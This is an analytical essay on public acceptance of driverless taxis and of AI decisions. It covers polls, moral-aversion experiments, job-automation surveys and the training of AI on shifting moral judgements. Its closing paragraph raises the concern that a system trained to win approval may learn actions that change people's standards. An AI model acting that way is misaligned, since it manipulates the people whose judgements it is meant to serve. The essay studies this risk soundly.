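In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 65% of Americans said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, while 7% said the driverless car was safer. Information may affect some people less than others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, reports that familiarity with self-driving cars reduced people's concerns, but less so among conservatives.

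### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could use Waymo's waiting lists to isolate the effect of riding. Tens of thousands of people signed up before the launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and all of them were presumably willing to ride. If Waymo admitted them in random order, researchers could compare those who had already ridden with those still waiting.

Pollsters could use the expansion of driverless taxi services to test how living near the cars affects people's acceptance of them. In late October 2026, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Pollsters could question people on both sides of a new service boundary before and after such an expansion. To test the effect of safety, they would need places with equal exposure to the cars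 but different accident records, which are hard to find when one company dominates.

None of the polls above surveyed the same residents repeatedly as driverless taxis arrived. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, called for studies of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023), which measured people's attitudes before and after a test ride in a driverless shuttle. Their attitudes as riders changed by more than chance would easily explain. A ride can therefore change how people feel about riding, but the study did not test whether it changes what they think a city should permit.

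Riding in driverless taxis probably can't by itself explain San Francisco's shift. At least 23% of the city's voters would have had to ride in one and change sides as a result. San Francisco has more driverless taxis for its size than Los Angeles, so more than 5% of its residents may well have used one, but it seems more likely that many people came to accept the cars after seeing them on the street or hearing about them from friends.

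### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's early public account of the crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business.

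San Francisco's first poll was taken a few weeks before this accident, so the accident can't explain the low support it found. Twenty-one months after the accident, support was 23 points higher than in that poll. It may have dipped in between, but if so, it recovered. Residents could see Cruise fail while Waymo kept operating throughout, so they may have blamed Cruise rather than driverless cars in general.

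The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle:

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Major accident since the previous survey listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – |
| Early 2019 | Over 70% | Uber test car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 |
| 2022 | 55% | – |
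| Early 2023 | 68% | – |
| 2025 | 61% | Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 |

Fear of self-driving cars was falling before the Uber death but rose again after it, Korosec reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). It was still high a year later, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), but by 2022 it had fallen well below its earlier level.

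The Cruise accident had no such visible effect on the national figures. My Central Oregon's *AAA* describes fear in 2025 as similar to that of 2024, so the first survey after the accident can't have found much more fear than the 68% of early 2023. The larger increase came earlier, between 2022 and 2023. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of respondents in the 2023 survey expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision, so some people may have been judging ordinary cars with such systems rather than driverless taxis.

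The recovery after the Uber death and the rise in San Francisco count against a backlash, which should have continued after the companies at fault withdrew their cars. Both changes are consistent with either habituation or learning.

### A moral judgement or a belief about safety

Doubts about safety could explain all the American opposition to driverless taxis. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 51% opposed allowing them locally, fewer than the 65% who thought an average human driver was safer. But 31% would allow the taxis and only 7% thought a driverless car was safer, so at least 24% would allow them without believing they were safer than an average driver. These people may think the cars are safe enough, or that passengers should be free to choose.

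Some objections to driverless taxis would remain even if the cars were proven safe. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose job losses, as many as chose technical malfunctions, and 40% chose confusion over liability after accidents. Futurism reports protests by Uber and Lyft drivers in San Francisco and rallies in other cities, many with union support. The objection about jobs is a moral one, but it would apply equally to a new railway that put drivers out of work. Only the objection about liability concerns delegating decisions to a machine, because it is about who is responsible for those decisions.

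A human driver doesn't always reassure passengers, either. MyNewsLA reports that 21% of women in Los Angeles County considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver. For a woman travelling home alone at night, delegating the driving to a machine means she isn't alone in a car with a stranger.

Most passengers and pedestrians want a driverless car not to hit anyone, so these issues have little in common with the Moral Machine survey, which asked people whom the car should spare in an unavoidable crash. As long as people share that aim, better evidence can settle much of their disagreement. It can't do the same for a dispute over whether youth should count for or against a defendant.

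Acceptance of driverless taxis may not spread to other machine decisions. A taxi passenger chooses the ride, knows within minutes whether it went well, and doesn't feel entitled to a hearing from the driver. A prisoner whose case is decided by a machine has no such choice and may well feel entitled to a hearing. Comfort doesn't reliably spread even between types of vehicle. The AAA Foundation found that American drivers grew less comfortable with automated taxis while growing more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven points since 2023, but a better opinion of AI's driving doesn't settle whether people will accept other machine decisions.

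Batur and Pendyala come closest to testing what riders think about control. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport. But they were no less likely to want a way to take manual control, or to think that communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. About three-quarters of all adults held each of these views. To find out whether acceptance spreads to other uses of AI, researchers would have to ask people about parole scores or welfare decisions before and after driverless taxis arrive, both in cities that get them and in cities that don't.

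## Acceptance of AI decisions since ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the summer of 2026, 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, while about one in 20 had ridden in a driverless car. But most of their contact with AI is with assistants they use, rather than machines that make decisions about them.

### Seven decisions before and after ChatGPT

Baumann and colleagues surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both samples judged the same seven decisions: detecting fake news on a social network, setting the premium for liability insurance, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing job applicants to interview, stopping a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. For each one, respondents said how acceptable it would be if an AI system made the decision, and which of the four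 levels of delegation would be best. The table gives the average across the seven decisions, leaving out the few who answered "I don't know":

| Answer | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **If an AI system made the decision** | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
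| **Best way to make the decision** | | |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Human decides with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides under human oversight | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Opinion moved towards human control on both questions between 2022 and 2023, with the biggest changes in the strictest answers, "not acceptable at all" and "human only". The share who found it acceptable for AI to make the decision fell from 36% to 32%, and the share who thought it best for AI to decide, either alone or under oversight, fell from 38% to 33%. Because the two questions gave such similar results, the wording of one of them is unlikely to explain the fall.

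In 2023, 73% of respondents still chose one of the three levels that involve AI, and a human decision with AI advice remained the most popular answer. Acceptance depended more on the decision than on the year. Around 40% found it entirely acceptable for AI to detect fake news, but only about 3% would accept AI stopping a patient's therapy without human oversight.

Baumann and colleagues report a statistically significant fall in acceptability for four of the seven decisions in one part of their paper and for five in another. The discrepancy doesn't affect the averages, but it leaves the result for one decision unclear. Demand for human control rose significantly for five decisions, including some that computers already make routinely. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (human only), the average for loans rose from 2.55 to 2.81, equivalent to about a quarter of respondents moving one level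 towards human control.

Some groups changed much more than others. Among people with only a general education, the share who wanted a human alone to diagnose patients rose from 18% to 31%, while graduates' views on AI diagnosis hardly changed. Acceptance fell significantly among women for five decisions, but among men only for loans. The largest difference was between language groups. The share who wanted only a human to decide on stopping therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, compared with 28% to 32% among German speakers.

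Only the timing connects the fall to ChatGPT. The survey had no comparison group of people unexposed to the chatbot, and Baumann and colleagues leave the cause open. In the second sample, 96% had heard of ChatGPT but 55% had never tried it, so most people knew it only from the news or from others. Baumann and colleagues did not analyse media coverage, but they suggest that stories about chatbots' biases and invented facts made people warier of AI, and that French-language and German-language media presented AI differently, which could explain why speakers of the two languages reacted so differently.

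If news of chatbot errors did cause the fall, people applied it very broadly. A chatbot's inventions are poor evidence about a program that calculates insurance premiums from past claims, because that program doesn't make up facts. The questionnaire's examples of AI included digital assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but in 2023 many people probably thought of a chatbot when they read "artificial intelligence". Respondents may therefore have imagined a chatbot deciding who leaves prison, a task it is poorly suited to.

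The result is weak evidence against habituation. ChatGPT was not setting insurance premiums or releasing prisoners in Switzerland, so using it for a few months could not have accustomed people to AI making those decisions. But the result does count against the idea that people who get used to AI as an assistant soon become comfortable with AI as a decision-maker.

In Britain, too, concern about AI grew as chatbots spread, although views of the benefits of most uses held steady. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 40% of people had used a system like ChatGPT by late 2024. Even for their own use, people's openness to these systems depended on the task. 67% had used or would use one to search for answers, but only 53% for help with a job application.

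### More use, little delegation

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* gives results from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of American surveys that began in late 2024. The latest survey, in July 2026, had 5,154 adult respondents. The share who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50% in the first survey to 72%, and 27% now used one every day.

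The survey also asked about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part. More would let AI assist without making the final decision (34% for hiring and 26% for parole).

These figures can't show change over time because Rutgers has not published earlier answers about the same five decisions. *Survey Reveals Concerns and Adoption Trends Around AI's Rising Influence*, which reports on Rutgers' first survey, covers other tasks. In late 2024, 48% of Americans supported using AI for household chores, while 57% disapproved of it performing surgery and 53% disapproved of it driving vehicles. Pew asked about parole scores in 2018, but its question was worded differently, so the results can't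 be compared to show a trend.

The monitor shows that wide use of AI and reluctance to delegate to it can exist together. In a country where 72% have used AI, only a small minority would let it decide alone, which suggests that regular contact does not quickly make people willing to hand it decisions about others. Swiss respondents already chose AI alone 8% of the time in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

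The growth in use is also weak evidence of approval, since 31% of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI. Over the same period, the share of adults who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to tell people when AI evaluates them or makes decisions about them, which people need to know before they can object to such a decision.

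Overall confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Experience with the technology probably did not cause these shifts, because Democrats and Republicans use much the same chatbots. The change of president between the two surveys is a more likely cause. The parties still largely agreed on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour of strict rules.

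### Rating AI higher and liking it less

Gallup's 2026 findings suggest that people can think better of AI's abilities while growing more hostile to its use. Compared with 2023, fewer Americans thought AI was worse than people at giving financial advice (down six points), giving medical advice (down five points), or driving. But the share who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

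In 2023, 40% already thought that AI did more harm than good, so the 2026 figure is a return to an earlier level after two years of improvement, not a steady decline since ChatGPT. Trust in businesses was still a little higher than in 2023. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and also found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, with trends similar to those in its 2022 survey.

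Most Americans who stopped calling AI worse than people at driving or giving advice now said it was about as good, rather than better. Accuracy therefore gave them no reason to prefer it. The share who thought AI was worse at making hiring recommendations had not changed, so doubts about its performance could still explain much of the refusal to let it choose employees.

Better performance may have made people more hostile to AI, because a machine that can do a job well threatens the income of people who do that job. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. A financial adviser who learns that AI now gives advice as well as she does could think more highly of its abilities and also worry more about it, without changing her moral principles.

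A question about medical scans separates performance from acceptance more directly. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans what they would rely on to read scans if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The 14% turned down a more accurate reader, so something mattered more to them than accuracy. The 81% may want a person to be responsible for the diagnosis, or they may think that two readers catch more tumours than one, which is a belief about performance. To distinguish these explanations, Quinnipiac would have to add that the human's corrections make the result worse on average.

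Americans also judge AI's ethics separately from its abilities. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 32% trusted it to make unbiased ones. Some people evidently think AI could treat everyone alike and still act unethically, for example by applying a harsh rule consistently.

Who stands to lose may also matter. Commenting on an earlier poll, Quinnipiac University (2025) observed that Americans objected to AI in decisions about jobs, loans and health care but were more open to it in policing and facial recognition. One of its professors suggested that people see the police uses as protecting society. People may also object less to these uses because few expect the police to be looking for them, whereas most expect to apply for a job at some point.

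### Users and non-users

If using AI makes people more favourable to it, users should differ from non-users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares them. It surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month:

| Share of each group | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the US to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
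| Expect it to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a positive effect on education | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Expect a negative effect on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative effect on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country, but the amount of use made no difference to answers about jobs and privacy. A general liking for AI should have affected those answers too, so heavy users seem to judge AI's benefits to them separately from the harm it may do them. The Rutgers survey also suggests this, since 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

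As with driverless taxis, users may be more favourable because people who already liked AI were more likely to try it. Differences by age also give reason to doubt that using AI does much to improve people's opinion of it. In the Annenberg survey, 85% of adults under 30 had used AI in the past month, compared with 66% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of the older group. Gallup also found that opinion had worsened most among the young, 47% of whom now thought that AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Young people's fears for their careers may outweigh any goodwill they gain from using AI.

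Regular use doesn't seem to teach people much about how AI works. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. If users are more favourable, better general knowledge of AI is probably not the reason. They could have learned something narrower, such as how often a chatbot gives them a useful answer.

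The Annenberg survey also tracked changes in the same people's views, as 1,241 of its respondents had answered many of the same questions in February and March 2026. The panel kept 93% of its original members, so dropouts can have distorted the results only slightly. Among those who answered twice, opposition to building data centres nearby rose by 12.5 points over four months. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3), so there may have been no change. Evidently, people can turn against one consequence of AI while their general view of it changes little.

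Individuals' general views were only moderately stable. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Some changes in individuals' answers would have cancelled out in the average, and some are probably noise, as when someone undecided between two answers picks a different one each time.

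The panel could help separate the effect of using AI from self-selection if researchers compared people who started using it between the two interviews with people who held similar views in the spring but did not start using it. The published results don't include that comparison, and the survey didn't ask which decisions a machine may make. Four months may also be too short to show an effect. Reported use did not grow in that time, as the share of respondents who reported no AI use in the past month rose from 16% to 21%.

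### Why people object to a machine's moral decisions

Surveys can show that people refuse to delegate, but experiments are better at showing why. The best-known are those by Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In the studies below, each with about 240 participants from the United States and Canada, half read that a human would make or had made a decision and half read that a machine would or had. They then rated whether it was appropriate for that decider to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether someone should forbid it. Bigman and Gray combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, on which a higher number means more permissible:

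| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and drone studies, the human and the machine made the same choice with the same result, so participants could not have been objecting to a worse outcome. In two other studies the decisions turned out well, and participants still thought it less permissible for the machine to make them than for the human, though some may have believed the machine had been lucky.

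Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think a moral decision requires a complete mind, with both agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the parole computer 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the human committee got 3.88 and 3.70. These differences statistically accounted for part of the gap in permissibility between the computer and the committee. For the failed surgery and the drone strike, no significant gap remained once they controlled for perceived mind.

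The wording probably made the ability to feel seem more important. In the surgery study, participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the doctor had plenty. Participants in the parole study read no such comparison, but they did read that a prisoner's remorse and the victims' emotional testimony were relevant to the decision. A scenario about calculating an insurance premium would give people less reason to care whether the decision-maker can feel.

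Bigman and Gray then tried three ways of reducing the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice, with a human making the final decision, reduced it, much as human review later did in the court experiments. Describing the machine as more expert also helped, but only when the description made its advantage over the human especially obvious. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling did not help. This is hard to square with the explanation that people object because machines can't feel, since a machine that seems to feel should then bother them less. Participants may not have believed the machine could feel, or the belief that machines can't feel may accompany the objection without causing it.

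There is little sign that years of conversation with fluent chatbots have led people to see more of a mind in machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including several kinds of AI. On average, they placed the AIs' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They rated ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. If Bigman and Gray are right about the role of mind, the main reason for the aversion still holds after ChatGPT's release.

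Later studies support the finding without repeating it exactly. The court experiments found a similar but smaller gap with thousands of participants. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four experiments with 2,604 participants, published by Myers and Everett in 2025. People distrusted artificial moral advisers, particularly those that gave utilitarian advice, which favours the greatest total benefit even at some individuals' expense. Limiting a machine to advice may therefore make its role more acceptable without making people trust what it recommends. Researchers would have to give the original scenarios, word for word, to new participants to learn whether the aversion has weakened since 2018.

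### What people do after seeing an algorithm fail

In most of these experiments, participants encounter a machine only once, and only by reading about it. In other studies, people watch an algorithm make predictions and then choose whether to rely on it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews this work, including the 2015 study in which Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion". People rely less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm is more accurate than human judgement.

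Suppose an algorithm misjudges ten of every hundred loan applicants and a bank manager misjudges twenty. Someone who sees the algorithm's errors may still go back to the manager. The review suggests two reasons. People may at first expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so any error shocks them, and they may doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes as a person would.

This helps explain how more contact with AI could lower acceptance. Chatbot users see the chatbot's errors, often several a week, while bank customers rarely find out that the bank's software has misjudged someone. If people judge all AI by the errors they can see, the spread of chatbots could damage the reputation of systems that make fewer errors. The research concerns reliance, though, not whether people think it permissible for a machine to decide.

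Aversion isn't universal either. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice, and may follow it even when they have good evidence against it. Experts in a field tend to be more averse than others. Better-educated people tend to be less averse, which matches the Swiss results.

People are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several remedies, including letting users adjust the algorithm's output, which may make them feel that the final decision is theirs. This resembles the effect of a brief human review in court and carries the same risk. A loan officer who can change a score by only a point or two might feel responsible for decisions that the software has in practice already made.

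### Jobs that people would keep for humans

If doubts about performance explain most refusals to delegate, people should become willing to delegate once they believe AI does the job better. In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley tested this across almost the whole American labour market. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how each of 2,357 adults twice rated a sample of occupations from a list of 940, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans.

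The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with existing AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. For 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, people found automation morally repugnant and rejected it however well the machine performed. For the remaining 30% or so, people did not support automation even if the machine performed better, but they did not consider it off-limits either.

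*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the study, lists the scores at both ends of a seven-point scale of moral repugnance:

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
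| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Administrative law judges settle disputes between citizens and government agencies, for example over benefits. They are the only workers in the left-hand column whose main task is to make decisions about other people, and they score almost as high as therapists and childcare workers. This fits the Rutgers results on hiring and parole. Transportation planners also make decisions that affect many people, but they don't hear individual cases.

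The totals are more reliable than the figures for single jobs. The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so the difference between therapists and administrative law judges could be sampling error. The difference between administrative law judges and file clerks is far too large for that.

The jump from 30% to 58% may exaggerate how much performance matters. Participants rated each job twice, and they may have felt that they ought to answer more favourably after hearing that the machine was now better and cheaper. The description also combined higher quality with a lower price, so it is impossible to tell how many people responded to each. Accepting that a job could disappear is also different from accepting a machine's authority over someone. A person might let AI replace a loan clerk who types up forms but insist that a human approve the loans.

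People were far more willing to let AI help with a job than take it over. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports 94–96% support in the study for AI as an aid to human workers. By contrast, about half of Americans in the Rutgers survey wanted no AI in decisions such as hiring and parole. Most of the 940 occupations involve no such decisions, which probably explains much of the difference.

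Other research finds more stubborn opposition. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies covering four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. Participants' attitudes to the four uses were also correlated, as if they reflected one moral attitude to AI in general. These findings are compatible with Friis and Riley's results, because Friis and Riley counted occupations. A minority who reject AI in every job might not show up in such a count, since the majority would still support automating file clerks.

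Answering "never" in a survey is weak evidence that someone holds a principle. In the British survey on facial recognition, more than half of those who had called live searches for suspects "never" acceptable later accepted them in murder cases. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition by agreement with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The measure deliberately leaves out expected consequences, so it can't show how the same people would judge a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

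People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. In 2025, Friis and Riley's participants had to imagine an AI that outperformed human workers at every job on the list. If the same people rated the jobs again after AI had overtaken humans in some of them, researchers could see whether acceptance rose as much as the earlier answers implied, and whether participants still objected to AI doing a hearing officer's job.

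## Training AI on moral judgements that its use may change

Developers sometimes train AI systems on people's moral judgements. This is part of value learning, which builds a system's goals from evidence of what people want or judge right. Much of that evidence comes from asking people to choose between two options. If their judgements change after they have experience with the system, it may apply a standard they no longer hold, or one they hold only because of the system.

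### From choices to weights

Most people can say which of two patients they would treat first, but few could say how many points a patient deserves for being 30 rather than 70. Chatbot developers also rely on comparisons when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls RLHF arguably the most common approach to alignment.

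The Bradley–Terry formula turns comparisons into scores. Each option has a positive score p, and the probability that someone picks option i over option j is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

People would therefore choose a patient with a score of 3 over a patient with a score of 1 in 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of cases. Researchers work backwards from the choices to find the scores. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three patients and 100 choices for each pair. People pick A over B 63 times, A over C 72 times, and B over C 58 times. With A's score set at 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These predict 64, 71 and 59 choices, which is close, but two adjustable scores can't match these three results exactly.

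The formula does not include time, so anyone who collects the choices in one week and uses the scores for ten years is assuming that people would keep choosing the same way.

Freedman and colleagues applied the formula to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Sometimes several sets would give the same number of patients a kidney, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

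To find a better way of breaking ties, the researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy ought to consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people each chose between the two patients in all 28 possible pairs. Based on these choices, the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

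The algorithm used these scores only to break ties. It could never pass over two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient, because the survey hadn't asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients. Even so, in simulations of five years of matching, patients with the best profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the worst, though the overall share of patients matched stayed at about 62%. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

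When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed, so a small shift in opinion would do no harm as long as the order held. But some scores were close. The formula implies that about 60% of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker (score 0.103) over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank (0.070). If a tenth of the public switched from the younger patient to the older one, the algorithm ought to break ties between them in favor of the older patient. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange.

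The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, collected judgements on a far larger scale. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the project gathered nearly 40 million data points, and one of its researchers said its original purpose was only to describe people's preferences. He and two colleagues later helped propose using the data to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers from 1.3 million people to build a system that could decide dilemmas nobody had voted on.

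Their method represents each person's views as a list of weights, such as how much it matters that a pedestrian is a child, and averages the lists. The car would add up the weights for each outcome and choose the one with the higher total. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examine whether this is fair to minorities. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of +1 and 40% give it −1, the average is +0.2, so the car would side with the majority in every case decided by that feature, not in 60% of them. Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers from each of 137 countries.

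Neither the kidney survey nor the Moral Machine included a question about whether a machine should make the choice at all. Someone who thinks only doctors should choose between patients could still pick one of the two shown on her screen, and her answer would help build the system she objects to.

### The same case on another day

People don't always give the same answer to the same moral question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people cases about which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 cases in each session appeared in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

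The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. In cases where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. In the three controversial cases, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people answered every repeated case the same way each time.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. This small gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions and were therefore less noisy than models fitted to one session's 60 answers. Even when the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, models of separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

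People were least consistent on close calls, where their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal totals. They also took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste probably doesn't explain the inconsistency. Some may have been indifferent, in which case they could pick a different patient each day without changing their minds. Developers learn little from easy cases about where someone draws the line, so they need the hard ones, which people answer least reliably.

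In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time. AI models were worse at predicting the choices of inconsistent people, and for the least consistent group, the models' errors generally increased as the training data got older.

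### Inconsistency or change

Suppose everyone has a firm view but gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, through a slip or a passing mood. If researchers ask the same question on two days, about 26% of people will answer differently (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), although nobody has changed their mind. The overall result will stay much the same, because switches in one direction cancel switches in the other. If 60% really favour patient A, both surveys will find about 57%. Real changes of mind may affect fewer people, but they last, and they shift the overall result if more people move one way than the other.

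Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating a case within one session, when people have had little time to reconsider. More disagreement between sessions than within one suggests that something has changed. Keswani and colleagues repeated cases within and between sessions. They found that models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which constant noise would not produce. However, the correlation was weak (−0.12), and the sessions spanned two weeks at most.

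Even a lasting change can be hard to interpret. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer would want to learn from reflection and ignore the effects of tiredness, but both can produce the same choices.

### A trial that changes its own verdict

Small changes in opinion can have large effects when a rule turns opinion into permission. Suppose the city council will permanently allow an AI system to rank housing applicants once 50% of residents find it acceptable. Currently 48% do, and the council runs a one-year trial. If living with the system raises acceptance by three points, to 51%, the trial itself will have produced the support needed for permission. If it lowers acceptance by five points, to 43%, support will be further below the threshold than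 before. Had acceptance started at 52%, the same fall would have removed a permission that already existed. Acceptance could realistically fall, as Swiss acceptance of AI decisions did after the release of ChatGPT.

Now suppose that the council leaves the verdict to a system trained on four surveys of residents, one before the trial and three during it. The table shows what the system would learn in three versions of the city:

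| Surveys used for training | Acceptance goes 48, 49, 50, 51% | Acceptance goes 48, 46, 45, 43% | Acceptance goes 52, 50, 49, 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial only | 48%: forbidden | 48%: forbidden | 52%: allowed |
| End of the trial only | 51%: allowed | 43%: forbidden | 47%: forbidden |
| All four, counted equally | 49.5%: forbidden | 45.5%: forbidden | 49.5%: forbidden |
| All four, recent ones counting more | 50.1%: allowed | 44.5%: forbidden | 48.5%: forbidden |

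In the last row, the system starts from the first survey and moves its estimate halfway towards each new result. Where acceptance rises from 48% to 51%, the verdict depends entirely on which surveys the developers use and how they weight them. Larger surveys would reduce sampling error, but the developers would still have to make that choice. They also would not show whether acceptance had risen through learning or habituation.

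### When a system's actions change its reward

In the housing example, the council decided to run the trial. The problem is harder when developers train a system to win approval, because training may favour actions that change people's standards as well as actions that meet them.

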